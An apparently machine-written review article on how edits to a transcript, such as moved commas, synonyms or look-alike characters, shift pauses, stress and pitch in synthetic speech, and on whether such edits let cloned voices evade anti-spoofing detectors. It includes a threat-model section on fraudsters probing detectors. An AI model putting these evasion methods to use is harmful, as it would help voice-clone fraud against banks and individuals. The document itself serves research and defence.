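# Adversarial Text Perturbations That Alter Prosody in Synthetic Speech

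## Prosody, speech synthesis and the detectors that look for fakes

Prosody is the rhythm, stress, pausing and intonation of speech, as distinct from its words and the speaker's voice. In *Mary likes to read books*, for example, a speaker who stresses *read* is correcting someone who thinks Mary writes books, while one who stresses *books* is correcting someone who thinks she reads magazines.

A text-to-speech (TTS) system, software that turns written text into spoken audio, has to give every sentence some prosody, often with little more than the text to guide it. A small change to that text, the transcript, can therefore change how the speech sounds. This matters to developers of anti-spoofing detectors, which classify recorded speech as human or machine-made. *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that replacing a few words in a transcript can cause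 a detector that correctly classified the original synthetic clip to misclassify the new one. It is harder to establish whether prosody misleads the detector, and published work often infers the answer without measuring prosody.

### The parts of prosody

Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. Its physical basis is the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the speaker's vocal folds open and close. In the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate a rate of 258 cycles a second for one vowel in a young woman's telephone call. The rise and fall of F0 over an utterance is its tune. *You know what I mean* is a yes-no question if F0 rises at the end and a statement if it drops.

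Duration is how long a sound, a syllable or a pause lasts. Loudness is how a listener perceives the power of the sound wave.

Stress works at two levels, the word and the sentence. Dictionaries mark lexical stress, which is the emphasis on a particular syllable within a word. The noun *content* is stressed on the first syllable and the adjective on the second. Speakers also make some words in a sentence stand out by giving them what linguists call a pitch accent. The accent falls on the lexically stressed syllable, so someone who emphasises *surprised* makes its second syllable longer, louder or different in pitch.

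An intonational boundary is a break between spoken phrases, such as the one Jurafsky and Martin place at the comma in "I wanted to go to London, but could only get tickets for France". *How Listeners Weight Acoustic Cues to Intonational Phrase Boundaries* gives three acoustic signs of such a break: a pause, longer syllables just before the break, and a pitch reset. Pitch tends to drift down over an utterance, and it resets by jumping back up after the break.

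Pitch and timing can change independently. For *The Multidimensional Battery of Prosody Perception (MBOPP)*, Jasmin, Dick and Tierney (2021) recorded a former actor reading 47 sentences, each with the emphasis in two different places. They kept only the opening clause, where the words were identical, and blended the two recordings with speech-morphing software. In some blends the pitch favoured one reading while the timing stayed halfway between the two, and in others the timing favoured one reading while the pitch stayed halfway. A change in prosody may therefore be a change in timing with no change in pitch, which a study that tracks only pitch will miss.

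A written sentence does not fully determine its prosody, and punctuation corresponds only loosely to the pauses and pitch of speech. *Syntactic and Prosodic Phrasal Alignment in Naturalistic Language* (Bannon, Hlachova and Ferreira, 2026) analysed unrehearsed descriptions of scenes from four earlier studies. A spoken break at the end of a grammatical phrase was only slightly more likely than chance. People who spoke more slowly also made more breaks, which fits the idea that speakers pause to plan what comes next. A TTS system's breaks come instead from the transcript, from the patterns in its training recordings and, in some systems, from a sample of the voice to imitate.

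### A sentence on its way through a synthesiser

*A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) divides a classic speech synthesiser into a text-analysis module, an acoustic model and a vocoder. The text-analysis module performs several steps in turn on an input such as *The lead singer left on Jan. 24, 1989.*

Speech synthesis begins with text normalisation, which rewrites anything that is not an ordinary word. "Jan. 24" becomes "January twenty-fourth" and "1989" becomes "nineteen eighty-nine". If the software treats the full stop after "Jan" as the end of a sentence, the speech will halt in the middle of the date. If it takes "1989" for a quantity instead of a year, the audio will contain "one thousand nine hundred and eighty-nine", which has twice as many syllables. A small change to the text can therefore alter the rhythm, and even the words, before the system processes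 any sounds. Tan and colleagues note that even models billed as fully end-to-end, meaning that one network goes from text to sound, need this step for raw text in practical use. The *text normalization* page in the documentation of Rime, a company that sells synthetic voices, describes a layer that expands numbers, dates and currency before its speech models run.

The synthesiser next converts letters to sounds. The same spelling can have more than one pronunciation: *lead* rhymes with *need* when it is a verb and with *bed* when it means the metal. Ferris (2016), in *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis*, built an English synthesiser for a university engineering project and met the same problem in "I dove towards the dove". Ferris's program guessed whether each word was a noun, a verb or something else, partly from the words around it, and chose the pronunciation accordingly. It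 found the right category 76.8% of the time on test data. A wrong guess can change a word's vowels and consonants, and in a word like *content* it also moves the stress. Since the guess depends on neighbouring words, replacing one word can change how the program pronounces the next.

The third job is to predict the prosody. Ferris's system paused at punctuation marks and let the user make volume, pitch and duration depend on the sentence's punctuation and on each word's category and frequency. Other classic systems predict prosody labels. For "Mary went to the store?", one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the labels would mark emphasis on *Mary* and *store* and a rising intonation for the whole sentence.

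*FastSpeech 2* (2020) describes a neural system that predicts numerical values for duration, pitch and energy directly, with a separate predictor for each. The duration predictor takes the sentence as a string of phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, and assigns each one a number of frames, which are thin time slices of audio. The designers added the three predictors because a text can be spoken in many acceptable ways, and the network needs extra information to settle on one. During training it receives the true durations, pitch and energy from the recordings, and in use it relies on its own predictions. An intonational boundary after *left* would show up as extra frames for the sounds of that word. Punctuation acts most directly at this step, and commas seem to matter a great deal. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025)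 found such breaks in synthetic speech mainly where the transcript had a comma.

The acoustic model then produces a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and the vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. In this arrangement the vocoder never receives the text, so an edit to the text can affect the vocoder's output only by changing the spectrogram.

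The classic design is convenient for studying text changes because an experimenter can add a comma, rerun the predictors and compare the old and new durations and pitch values before the system generates any audio.

### Systems with no prosody stage

Much recent speech synthesis generates sound the way a chatbot continues a text. *Text-to-Speech* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a system that first uses an audio codec, a program that compresses and restores sound, to turn speech into discrete tokens. The codec in its example, ENCODEC, reduces 24,000 measurements a second to 75 vectors a second, then replaces each vector with eight tokens. The first token identifies the closest match in a fixed list of stored vectors, and each later token identifies the closest match to the error that remains. A language model receives the transcript and perhaps three seconds of the desired voice, and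 generates new audio tokens, which the codec's decoder turns back into sound.

Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a commercial example. Its engineers took two Llama models, which Meta had built for text, and added 65,536 audio tokens to their vocabulary. Each second of speech takes 50 tokens. With $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the text tokens and $y_1,\dots,y_S$ for the audio tokens, the model learns the probability

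$$P(y_1,\dots,y_S \mid x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{s=1}^{S}P(y_s \mid x_1,\dots,x_T,\;y_1,\dots,y_{s-1}).$$

This product has no term for pitch or duration. The model lengthens a word by generating more tokens for it, and the choice of tokens implicitly determines the word's pitch. Every audio token also depends on the whole transcript, so a comma near the beginning can in principle affect the last syllable.

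The formula also means that the same transcript gives somewhat different audio on two runs, because systems of this kind usually draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities. If an experimenter moves a comma, synthesises the sentence again and finds that the pitch has changed, the comma may not be the cause. The experimenter can check by synthesising both versions several times.

In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) examined where intonation comes from in two systems, CSM and Fish Audio S2. Both have a large network, the backbone, that moves forward in time, and a smaller one that fills in the finer tokens of each frame. They generated three short sentences in ten voices, three times with a final full stop and three times with a question mark in its place. They counted a recording as rising if the pitch at the end of its last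 word was above the pitch at the start by more than a set margin. With a full stop, 17% of the recordings rose in each system. With a question mark, 93% rose in CSM and 98% in S2.

They then transplanted parts of one computation into the other. When the smaller network rebuilt the last word of the full-stop version using the backbone's internal state from the question-mark version, 90% of the recordings rose in pitch in both systems. Transplanting the first and coarsest token of each frame instead barely changed the intonation. The backbone's internal state therefore carries the intonation, in a long list of numbers with no entry labelled as pitch.

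This state already represents something like intonation, rather than just recording a question mark for the smaller network to interpret. Vigneaux and Cole tested this with human recordings of rising and falling tunes whose transcripts had no punctuation. The difference in internal state between human rises and human falls pointed in a similar direction to the difference between the two punctuation marks (a cosine similarity of 0.66 in CSM and 0.44 in S2, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones).

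Their other attempts to control intonation through the prompt had much less effect. Eighteen style tags for tones such as questioning or uncertain left S2's pitch indistinguishable from the untagged baseline. However, the experiment covered only three English sentences with the contrast at the end of each, so a comma in mid-sentence may behave differently. The full-stop versions also came out flat where a human speaker's pitch would fall, and there was no listening test.

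### What a detector takes in and puts out

An anti-spoofing detector takes only an audio clip as input and returns a score, typically the probability that the clip is bona fide speech (recorded from a human speaker) rather than spoofed speech (synthetic or converted). Comparing the score with a threshold classifies the clip as bona fide or spoofed.

The detector never receives the transcript, so an edit to the text can affect the score only through the sound. The edit may change the prosody or which vowels and consonants occur. A detector may also have learned a linguistic bias, meaning that it relies on what is said, because the real and fake clips in its training data contained different sentences.

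The usual summary of a detector's quality is the equal error rate (EER): the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. Lower is better. A toy test with ten real and ten fake clips shows how it works. Suppose that the detector gives these scores, where a higher score means "more likely human":

- Real clips: 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.79, 0.72, 0.64, 0.41, 0.28
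- Fake clips: 0.69, 0.58, 0.36, 0.31, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03

The detector accepts a clip as real if its score reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Real clips rejected | Fake clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

A low threshold lets fakes through and a high one turns real speakers away. At 0.50 the two rates meet, so the EER is 20%. (With real data they seldom meet exactly, and evaluators interpolate between the nearest thresholds.)

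Suppose someone now edits the transcript behind the fake that scored 0.36 and synthesises it again, and the new clip scores 0.75. A bank with a fixed threshold of 0.50 now accepts three of the ten fakes instead of two. But the EER is still 20%, because at a threshold of 0.60 the detector rejects two real clips and accepts two fakes. The EER is measured at whichever threshold makes the two error rates equal, so here it doesn't reflect the extra fake that the bank accepts.

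Studies of attacks therefore tend to report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially detected fakes that the detector accepts as real after the edit. At the threshold of 0.50, the detector caught eight fakes before the edit and accepted one of them as real afterward, so the attack success rate is 12.5%.

### When a change to the text is adversarial

A text perturbation is a small change to a transcript, such as a moved comma, a misspelling or a replaced word. People often make such changes by accident. A perturbation is adversarial when someone chooses it for its effect on a detector while keeping the message intact.

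Nguyen and colleagues put this into symbols. Let $G$ be a TTS system that turns a transcript $T$ into audio, and let $F$ be a detector that returns 0 for spoofed and 1 for bona fide. The detector is linguistically sensitive to that TTS system if, for a transcript whose audio it correctly flags, there is an altered transcript $\tilde{T}$ with

$$\mathrm{SIM}(T,\tilde{T})=1,\qquad F(G(T))=0,\qquad F(G(\tilde{T}))=1.$$

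The condition $\mathrm{SIM}=1$ requires the new transcript to keep the meaning and grammatical structure of the old one closely enough that a person would not easily suspect a trick. Everything else stays fixed, including the voice and the synthesis software, and nobody edits the audio directly.

The definition applies to a pair of one detector and one synthesiser, and a detector may be sensitive to one synthesiser's output and hardly at all to another's. A single altered transcript is enough to satisfy the definition, and few detectors are so good that no such transcript exists, so the success rate over many transcripts is more informative than the bare fact of sensitivity. The notation also treats $G$ as a function that gives one output for each input. If a synthesiser draws its tokens at random, the verdict might flip when the unchanged transcript is synthesised again, and a fair count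 has to subtract those cases.

The acoustic change in such an attack is unintended in the sense that the attacker wants the detector to fail but does not choose a pitch curve or the length of a pause. The synthesiser determines these when it processes the new text. Text perturbations therefore differ from attacks that add noise to a finished recording or alter its volume, and from ordinary prosody control, such as SSML, a markup language in which a user can write pitch and speaking rate into the input.

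### Surface changes and wording changes

Text perturbations fall into two groups. Surface changes alter only the punctuation, capitals or spacing. Wording changes replace words, which changes the sounds spoken as well as the prosody.

Wording changes and surface changes support very different conclusions. If a detector accepts a clip after a wording change, the new clip has different vowels and consonants, probably a different length, perhaps a rarer word, and a new rhythm and tune. Any of these might have changed the score, and the verdict alone cannot show which. A surface change should leave the phonemes the same, which makes prosody a much more likely cause. It is still not the only possible one, because a token-based system regenerates the whole clip and may also alter the voice quality or the faint background noise. To show that prosody was the cause, an experimenter would have to measure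 it, and preferably change it while keeping everything else constant, as Jasmin and colleagues did with their blended recordings.

Some edits are hard to classify as surface changes. Writing "1989" in place of "nineteen eighty-nine" keeps the spoken words the same only if the normaliser expands the digits as a year. A misspelling may or may not change the sounds. The practical test is to compare the phonemes that the synthesiser spoke before and after the edit, and to count the edit as a surface change only if they match.

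A surface change can also alter the meaning. Adding commas to *fish fingers and fruit* to make *fish, fingers, and fruit* adds boundaries, but it also turns a list of two items into a list of three, so this edit would fail the similarity condition in Nguyen and colleagues' definition. Replacing a full stop with a question mark would also fail it, even though that edit has the clearest effect on intonation in Vigneaux and Cole's recordings.

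## Measured effects of text changes on prosody

Researchers have measured fairly well how punctuation changes the timing of synthetic speech, but they know much less about its effect on stress and very little about its effect on pitch. The most careful work on timing is *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems*, by Charlotte Pouw, Afra Alishahi and Willem Zuidema, who tested whether the pauses in synthetic speech follow a sentence's grammar or just its commas. They added and removed commas without changing any words, so their experiments also test surface changes, though they were not studying detectors.

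They chose three systems that anyone can download: Tacotron 2 (2018), SpeechT5 (2022) and Parler-TTS (2024). Tacotron 2 and SpeechT5 produce spectrograms, while Parler-TTS generates audio tokens one after another. They timed the words and pauses with forced alignment, which uses a transcript to mark where each word in a recording starts and ends. They looked for two signs of an intonational boundary, a lengthened word and a pause after it, and did not measure pitch.

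### One comma in a confusing sentence

*When Roger left the house was dark* is a garden path sentence. Most readers take *left the house* as a unit and have to start again when they reach *was*, because the break belongs after *left*. Pouw and colleagues collected 45 sentences of this kind from older experiments on human listeners and synthesised each one with and without a comma at the break.

The systems lengthened *left* and paused after it only when the comma was present. Without the comma, they occasionally paused after *house*, which is the right place to pause in a different sentence, *When Roger left the house it was dark*. Sentences of that type are more common, and Pouw and colleagues think the systems fall back on the most common pattern. In the test sentence, the word *was* rules that pattern out, but it had no visible effect on the pauses.

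Deleting one comma can remove a pause, shorten the word before it and sometimes create a new pause two words later, even though the words and the sentence's only grammatical reading stay the same.

The experimenters found the same dependence on commas in sentences where a phrase could belong to either of two words. In *The boy looked at the painting with much enthusiasm*, the final phrase describes how he looked, but in *The boy looked at the painting with muted colors*, it describes the painting. Human speakers sometimes mark this difference with a break. In an older experiment that Pouw and colleagues describe, people who knew that *Tap the frog with the flower* was ambiguous made a break after *frog* when they meant that the flower should be used for tapping. The experimenters tested the TTS systems on 1,296 sentences of each type, made by filling a template with different phrases. Without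 a comma, the systems made no break before *with* in either type. They made one when there was a comma, but the experimenters added commas only to the *enthusiasm* type because a comma would look wrong in the other.

### Ordinary sentences

Garden path sentences are hard for people too, so they may make the systems look worse than they are. For a fairer test, Pouw and colleagues took sentences of 7 to 15 words from Simple Wikipedia, each with a single comma at a major grammatical break, and compared four conditions.

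| Condition | Example, with the measured position in brackets | Boundary in the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical break and comma | Most links are blue, [here] but they can be any color. | Strongest |
| Grammatical break, no comma | Most links are blue [here] but they can be any color. | Weaker |
| Comma in an unnatural place | Most links are blue but they can, [here] be any color. | Slightly stronger than for a grammatical break alone |
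| Neither | Most links are blue but they can [here] be any color. | None |

All three systems showed this pattern. They respond to grammar when it is simple, so deleting the comma before *but* weakens the break without removing it. A misplaced comma has a more striking effect because it creates a break in the middle of a clause.

Pouw and colleagues also compared the pauses with listeners' ratings of how natural each system sounds. For the sentences without commas, they calculated precision, the share of a system's pauses that fell at the grammatical break, and recall, the share of grammatical breaks that got a pause. Precision and ratings both rose from Tacotron 2 (rated 3.52 on a five-point scale) to SpeechT5 (3.65) to Parler-TTS (3.92), but SpeechT5 had higher recall than Parler-TTS. They suggest that a misplaced pause lowers ratings more than a missing one.

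That may be true, but three systems are not enough to show it. Pouw and colleagues also point out that the ratings come from separate studies with different methods. Tacotron 2's developers reported a rating of 4.53, which would make the oldest system the highest rated and break the pattern.

*Acoustic gap placement in second-language read speech production* (2026), a study of people reading aloud, warns that a gap between words in a forced alignment is not always a silent pause. This matters more for claims about exactly how long a synthetic pause lasts than for comparisons of the same sentence with and without a comma, because the aligner should make similar mistakes on both versions. People in that study paused at most punctuation marks, though many readers skipped at least one, so pausing at commas is normal for a human reader and not in itself a sign of synthetic speech.

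### How well the text predicts a pause

To see what besides a comma might lengthen a pause, Pouw and colleagues fitted regression models that predict pause length from features including the comma, the presence of a clause boundary, the types of word on either side, the length of the sentence and several measures of its grammatical structure. They fitted the models to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the explained variance (R²) on the test data, which would be 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

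| System | Pause length | Length of the word before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 (2018) | .44 | .42 |
| SpeechT5 (2022) | .30 | .44 |
| Parler-TTS (2024) | .14 | .37 |

The comma was the strongest predictor of pause length for all three systems. Clause boundaries helped predict the pauses of SpeechT5 and Parler-TTS, and conjunctions mattered too. Replacing a conjunction might therefore alter a pause even if the punctuation stays the same.

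Parler-TTS's pauses were hard to predict. Pouw and colleagues suggest that the system relies on features they left out, or on complicated combinations of the ones they included. Chance could also be a reason, since Parler-TTS can read the same sentence differently on each run, and text features can't predict that variation.

### Retraining without commas

These systems may have learned their dependence on commas from their training data. Pouw and colleagues examined about 12,000 sentences from the recordings used to train Parler-TTS and found that common prepositions appeared almost five times as often without a pause before them as with one. A system trained on this material would probably not learn to pause before *with* unless a comma is there.

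They then trained Parler-TTS further on about 5,000 sentences (six hours of speech) in which the speaker had paused before a preposition. They deleted every comma from the transcripts, so the pauses were in the audio but not marked in the text. They tested the model on sentences in which *as*, *for*, *to* or *with* could play two different roles. For example, a pause is natural in *The child picked up the toy for he wanted to play with it*, but not in *The child picked up the toy for his friend*. They wrote 30 sentences for each role and synthesised each one three times with different random seeds.

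The retrained system paused for longer before all four words, and the increase was larger where a pause belonged. Pouw and colleagues then tried 5,000 sentences like the ones about the boy and the painting, using speech generated by Tacotron 2 with pauses in the right places. This second attempt failed because Parler-TTS learned to pause longer before *with* by the same amount whether or not the pause made sense. They leave open whether the cause was the synthetic speech, the amount of data or something else.

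In the successful attempt, six hours of speech were enough to change how Parler-TTS paused, so a comma may have a quite different effect in a system with different training data. Even within Parler-TTS, Pouw and colleagues tried only one voice.

### Commas in newer systems

Commas may have less influence on many of today's voices, which are newer than the ones in that study. Developers often transcribe their training recordings with speech-recognition software. *SwanVoice* (2026), which describes a system for long monologues and dialogues, points out that such software adds punctuation to make the text readable, and the punctuation may have little to do with where the speaker paused. A system trained on these transcripts may ignore some commas and pause where there are none, but this would need testing on particular voices.

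The closest thing to such a test is in *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether automatic judges of speech quality detect the same faults as trained linguists. The researchers needed recordings with known faults, and they made some by altering the text given to Sonic-3, a commercial system from Cartesia. To misplace a boundary, they put a comma in the middle of a phrase, as in *I dropped my, keys*. Three linguists listened to each recording, and the majority heard a misplaced boundary in 45 of the 58 recordings meant to have one. Across all ten kinds of fault in the study, the linguists heard the fault in question in only 13 of 376 recordings meant to be clean.

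Changes to the text clearly still move prosodic boundaries in a current commercial system. The result of 45 out of 58 combines misplaced commas with other alterations, such as garden path sentences with no comma and words run together without a space, so it does not give the success rate of misplaced commas alone. The linguists also judged by ear, so they could report that a break sounded wrong, but not how long the pause was or how much the preceding word had stretched.

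This effect may be especially easy to produce in English. *Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (2026) notes that English punctuation often gives a direct cue to pause, while a Thai phrase boundary may have no mark. Its test of pause placement on 210 long sentences therefore accepted pauses at spaces, punctuation marks and other positions that a language model judged suitable. For Thai, changing the spaces would make more sense as a test than moving commas.

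### When the length of the text sets the length of the speech

So far the effects of text on timing are ones that the systems learned from data. Some recent systems also have a rule, written by their designers, that links the two directly. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, describe a system that generates a whole clip at once instead of moving forward through time, so it needs to know the length of the clip before it starts. It works this out from the number of characters in the text. *EmphTTS* (2026) gives the rule as

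$$\hat{L}_{\text{target}} = T_{\text{target}} \cdot \frac{L_{\text{prompt}}}{T_{\text{prompt}}}$$

where $L_{\text{prompt}}$ is the length of the voice sample to imitate, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the number of text tokens in the sample's transcript (for English, letters, spaces and punctuation marks) and $T_{\text{target}}$ is the number in the new text.

If a six-second voice sample has a 90-character transcript, its rate is 15 characters per second. *When Roger left the house was dark.* has 35 characters, so at that rate the clip will last 2.33 seconds. Adding a comma after *left* makes 36 characters and 2.40 seconds. If the system pauses for longer than the extra 0.07 seconds, it has to speak the words faster. Parler-TTS does not have this constraint because it generates speech step by step until it produces a token that marks the end.

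Under this rule, spelling also affects duration. With the same voice sample, "nineteen eighty-nine" adds 1.33 seconds to the clip and "1989" adds 0.27 seconds, although a person would say both the same way. The sentence with digits will sound rushed unless the software writes out the number before counting characters. Replacing a word with a synonym, the usual edit in tests of detectors, can have a similar effect. *Strength* has eight letters and one syllable, while *energy* has six letters and three syllables, so replacing *strength* with *energy* gives the system 0.13 seconds less to say two more syllables.

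These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured from real output. Experiments with the rule have mostly concerned the voice sample. *Adaptive Duration Model for Text Speech Alignment* (2025) compared the rule with other ways of setting duration on Chinese speech. The rule was very accurate when the sample and the new text came from similar speaking situations, and far off when they did not.

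Later versions of the system replace this rule with an estimate of speaking rate. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS* (2025) estimates the speaker's rate from the voice sample, in phonemes, syllables or words per second, and then counts the same units in the new text. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) keeps the syllable version. Adding a comma or respelling a word without changing its sound adds no syllables, so neither edit changes the length of the clip any longer. A longer synonym lengthens the clip only if it has more syllables. The same edit to a transcript could therefore change the speaking rate in the original F5-TTS but not in a successor.

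### Stress

The most direct evidence on stress comes from a test of quotation marks. In the study with Sonic-3, Bamgbose and colleagues put them around function words, grammatical words that speakers normally don't stress, to make the voice stress the wrong word, as in *Type out three lists "of" orders*. In 53 of 79 cases, the majority of the linguists heard misplaced stress. In the other 26, the system may have ignored the marks or changed the stress too slightly to notice. Bamgbose and colleagues describe the marks as Cartesia's own way of requesting emphasis, so other voices may respond to them less.

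*Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a change elsewhere in the transcript can move the stress in a sentence. It uses 113 sentences, each paired with two contexts that call for stress on different words. In *She published the essay in the winter issue*, a speaker will stress *winter* if someone has just said that the essay ran in the spring, but *published* if someone thought that she had only sent a draft.

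One experiment tested six speech systems, most of them released recently, and used a program called WhiStress to identify the stressed words in the audio. Putting the context before the sentence made almost no difference. CosyVoice3 stressed the intended word 32.3% of the time without the context and 36.3% with it, while Qwen3-TTS fell from 42.5% to 35.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points. Even with the context, no system stressed both versions of a sentence correctly in more than 3.5% of the pairs. The text did contain the necessary information, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model given only the text, chose correctly for both versions in 76.1% of the pairs.

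Marking the target word in a system's own notation worked better, raising the share of correctly stressed words to about 52% in both CosyVoice3 and GPT-4o-mini-tts. Without such marks, stress seems to depend mainly on the sentence.

Small changes in stress are hard to measure confidently because people often disagree about where stress falls. When three listeners marked the stressed words in 50 synthetic recordings, each pair's agreement was between 0.29 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program WhiStress agreed with their majority vote at 0.32, about as well as another listener would. That is enough to compare systems over hundreds of sentences, but not to tell whether editing one transcript has shifted the stress in one clip. Turetzky and colleagues add that the program may detect loudness more readily than subtle changes in pitch.

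Capital letters have had less attention, although writers often use them for emphasis. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes them in one of the six categories of its 1,645 test sentences. The 280 sentences in that category also contain stretched vowels, hyphenated syllables, stuttering and full stops between words to slow the reader down. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listened to two systems reading the same sentence and picked the better one. Systems differed widely in this category, with win rates against a fixed opponent ranging from 6.6% for an open system called Bark to 82.1% for one voice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark doesn't compare sentences with capitals to the same sentences without them, so the scores don't measure how much stress capitals add.

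### Misspellings and look-alike characters

Experiments with damaged spelling are more systematic, but they measure something else. *Pixel-TTS* (Arigala, Gangwar et al., 2026) presents a system that receives each character as a small picture instead of a code number, so characters that look alike have similar inputs even if they come from different alphabets. The paper compares this system with a conventional baseline, a relative of F5-TTS, on 1,127 English test sentences. One test replaced letters with look-alike characters, and the other used digits that resemble letters, such as 3 for *e*. The probability of replacement was raised from 0.1 to 1.0.

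They scored the speech by having a recogniser transcribe it and counting wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the original. This word error rate can exceed 100% if there are enough extra words. They also used UTMOS, a program that predicts how highly listeners would rate a recording out of five.

| Change to the text | System | Word error rate, from least to most damage | Predicted quality |
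|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | Baseline | 26.67% to 119.55% | 3.97 to 3.21 |
| Look-alike characters | Pixel-TTS | 5.00% to 34.88% | 4.01 to 3.81 |
| Digits for letters | Baseline | 15.35% to 101.15% | 4.01 to 3.47 |
| Digits for letters | Pixel-TTS | 9.87% to 77.18% | 3.99 to 3.71 |

The baseline's word error rate was 2.53% on undamaged text, and even the lowest level of look-alike character substitution increased it tenfold. This is probably because the baseline supports only 75 characters. When Arigala and colleagues gave it German, French and Dutch text, it treated unsupported characters as blank filler, and it presumably does the same with look-alike letters.

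Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, found smaller losses in a system that could learn from damaged text. MatchaTTS, trained end to end on their task, had a word error rate of 10.93% on 3,930 sentences with corrupted spelling. With a text encoder that they had trained separately and then frozen, the rate was 21.54% if the encoder had been trained to recover the correct letters, and 99.22% if it had been trained only to produce similar internal representations for damaged and clean text.

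None of these numbers measures prosody. Word error rate shows how accurately a recogniser transcribes the words, and a sentence can be clear even with a pause in the wrong place. The quality score is a poor substitute for a measure of prosody. Bamgbose and colleagues tested the next version of the program, UTMOSv2, on the recordings from their own study. Its scores responded to changes in speaking rate and pitch, but distinguished misplaced boundaries from correct ones no better than chance. A score like this could easily miss an odd pause caused by a misspelling.

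Heavy spelling damage is also a poor model of an adversarial edit, which has to leave the message intact. The baseline garbled about a quarter of the words even at the lightest setting for look-alike characters. A single misspelling that sounds the same as the correct word would be more relevant. Researchers could study it by comparing durations and pitch before and after the edit, as Pouw and colleagues did with the durations around a comma.

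### Pitch

There is less evidence on intonation than on any other part of prosody. The clearest result still comes from Vigneaux and Cole, who replaced full stops with question marks in only three sentences.

The larger studies do not fill the gap. Bamgbose and colleagues included 80 recordings with faulty intonation, but they made the faults by altering the pitch of finished audio, so the recordings are not evidence of how text affects prosody. Manku and colleagues included a category of 280 items built around questions, but Gemini judged these as a whole, without pitch tracking.

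Pouw and colleagues left out pitch because earlier research suggests that duration alone is a reliable sign of an intonational boundary, and that pitch and loudness vary more from speaker to speaker. That is a good reason if the aim is to find out whether a boundary is there, but it is less helpful for explaining how a detector behaves, because a detector receives the whole sound and might respond to a change in pitch that came with the pause. Ordinary pitch-tracking software could measure pitch in the same 45 garden path sentences.

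## Who could exploit the effect, and on which voice systems

A shifted pause or stress does harm only if someone has a reason to cause it or it happens by accident at a bad moment. Security researchers use a threat model to specify what an attacker controls, can observe and wants, and what else must be true for harm to follow. These conditions differ greatly among a fraudster with a cloned voice, a stranger whose message someone else's assistant reads aloud, and a person who makes a typo.

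### A fraudster with a cloned voice

The attacker writes the transcript, chooses the synthesiser and supplies the voice sample to imitate. They want the audio to pass as human speech when a bank, call centre or online platform runs an anti-spoofing detector on it.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the fraudster can send clips to the detector and see its scores, but cannot look inside it. That is realistic for a detector sold as an online service, which a fraudster could pay to use, but less so for a bank's phone line, where a caller never sees a score and may learn only that the call has ended. Queries also cost money, so Nguyen and colleagues tested the commercial detectors on 100 transcripts instead of the 1,439 they used elsewhere.

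The researchers also trained statistical models to predict a detector's verdicts from measurable features of the altered text and audio. The best model scored 76.5% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They conclude that a fraudster could develop attacks on such a model without full access to the real detector. This probably overstates the danger, because some of the most informative features, such as the detector's accuracy on labelled clips, came from the detector itself.

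For an edited transcript to lead to a theft, the bank must also run a detector and act on its verdict, and that verdict must depend mostly on the audio. Biometric Update describes a credit union, MSUFCU, that uses software from Pindrop to examine the sound of a call together with device data, the caller's behaviour and network information. Editing the transcript can change only the sound.

The fraudster also has to know in advance what to say, which is difficult in a phone conversation. A fraudster who uses software to convert their own live speech into the cloned voice has no transcript to edit. If a bank identifies customers by a set phrase, the caller cannot change the wording. Finally, the effect has to survive the telephone line, which narrows the frequency range and compresses the sound. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, as they passed their clips straight from the synthesiser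 to the detector.

The closest Nguyen and colleagues come to a real fraud is a simulated phone call, based on a case in which fraudsters posing as the actor Brad Pitt took more than $800,000 from a French woman. ChatGPT wrote the dialogue, and F5-TTS spoke the fraudster's lines in a cloned voice. A commercial detector rejected the original lines but rated the reworded ones as probably human. The simulation does not show that the real fraudsters reworded anything or faced a detector.

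### Cloned voices in real frauds

Criminals use cloned voices to steal money. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive, then a call in which the cloned voice of a senior lawyer confirmed its instruction. The bank recovered more than half of the money. In 2025, fraudsters imitating an Italian minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities recovered.

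In an older case, which the Philadelphia Fed dates to October 2021, a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates approved a $35 million transfer after hearing an executive's synthetic voice. The manager had spoken to the real executive before but noticed nothing wrong. *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech Michael Barr (2025) gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes a failed voice-cloning attempt at Ferrari. The clone reproduced the chief executive's southern Italian accent, but another executive asked a personal question that the caller could not answer.

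In all these cases the voice had to convince a person. None of the accounts mentions an anti-spoofing detector, so the fraudsters had no known reason to edit their scripts to get past one.

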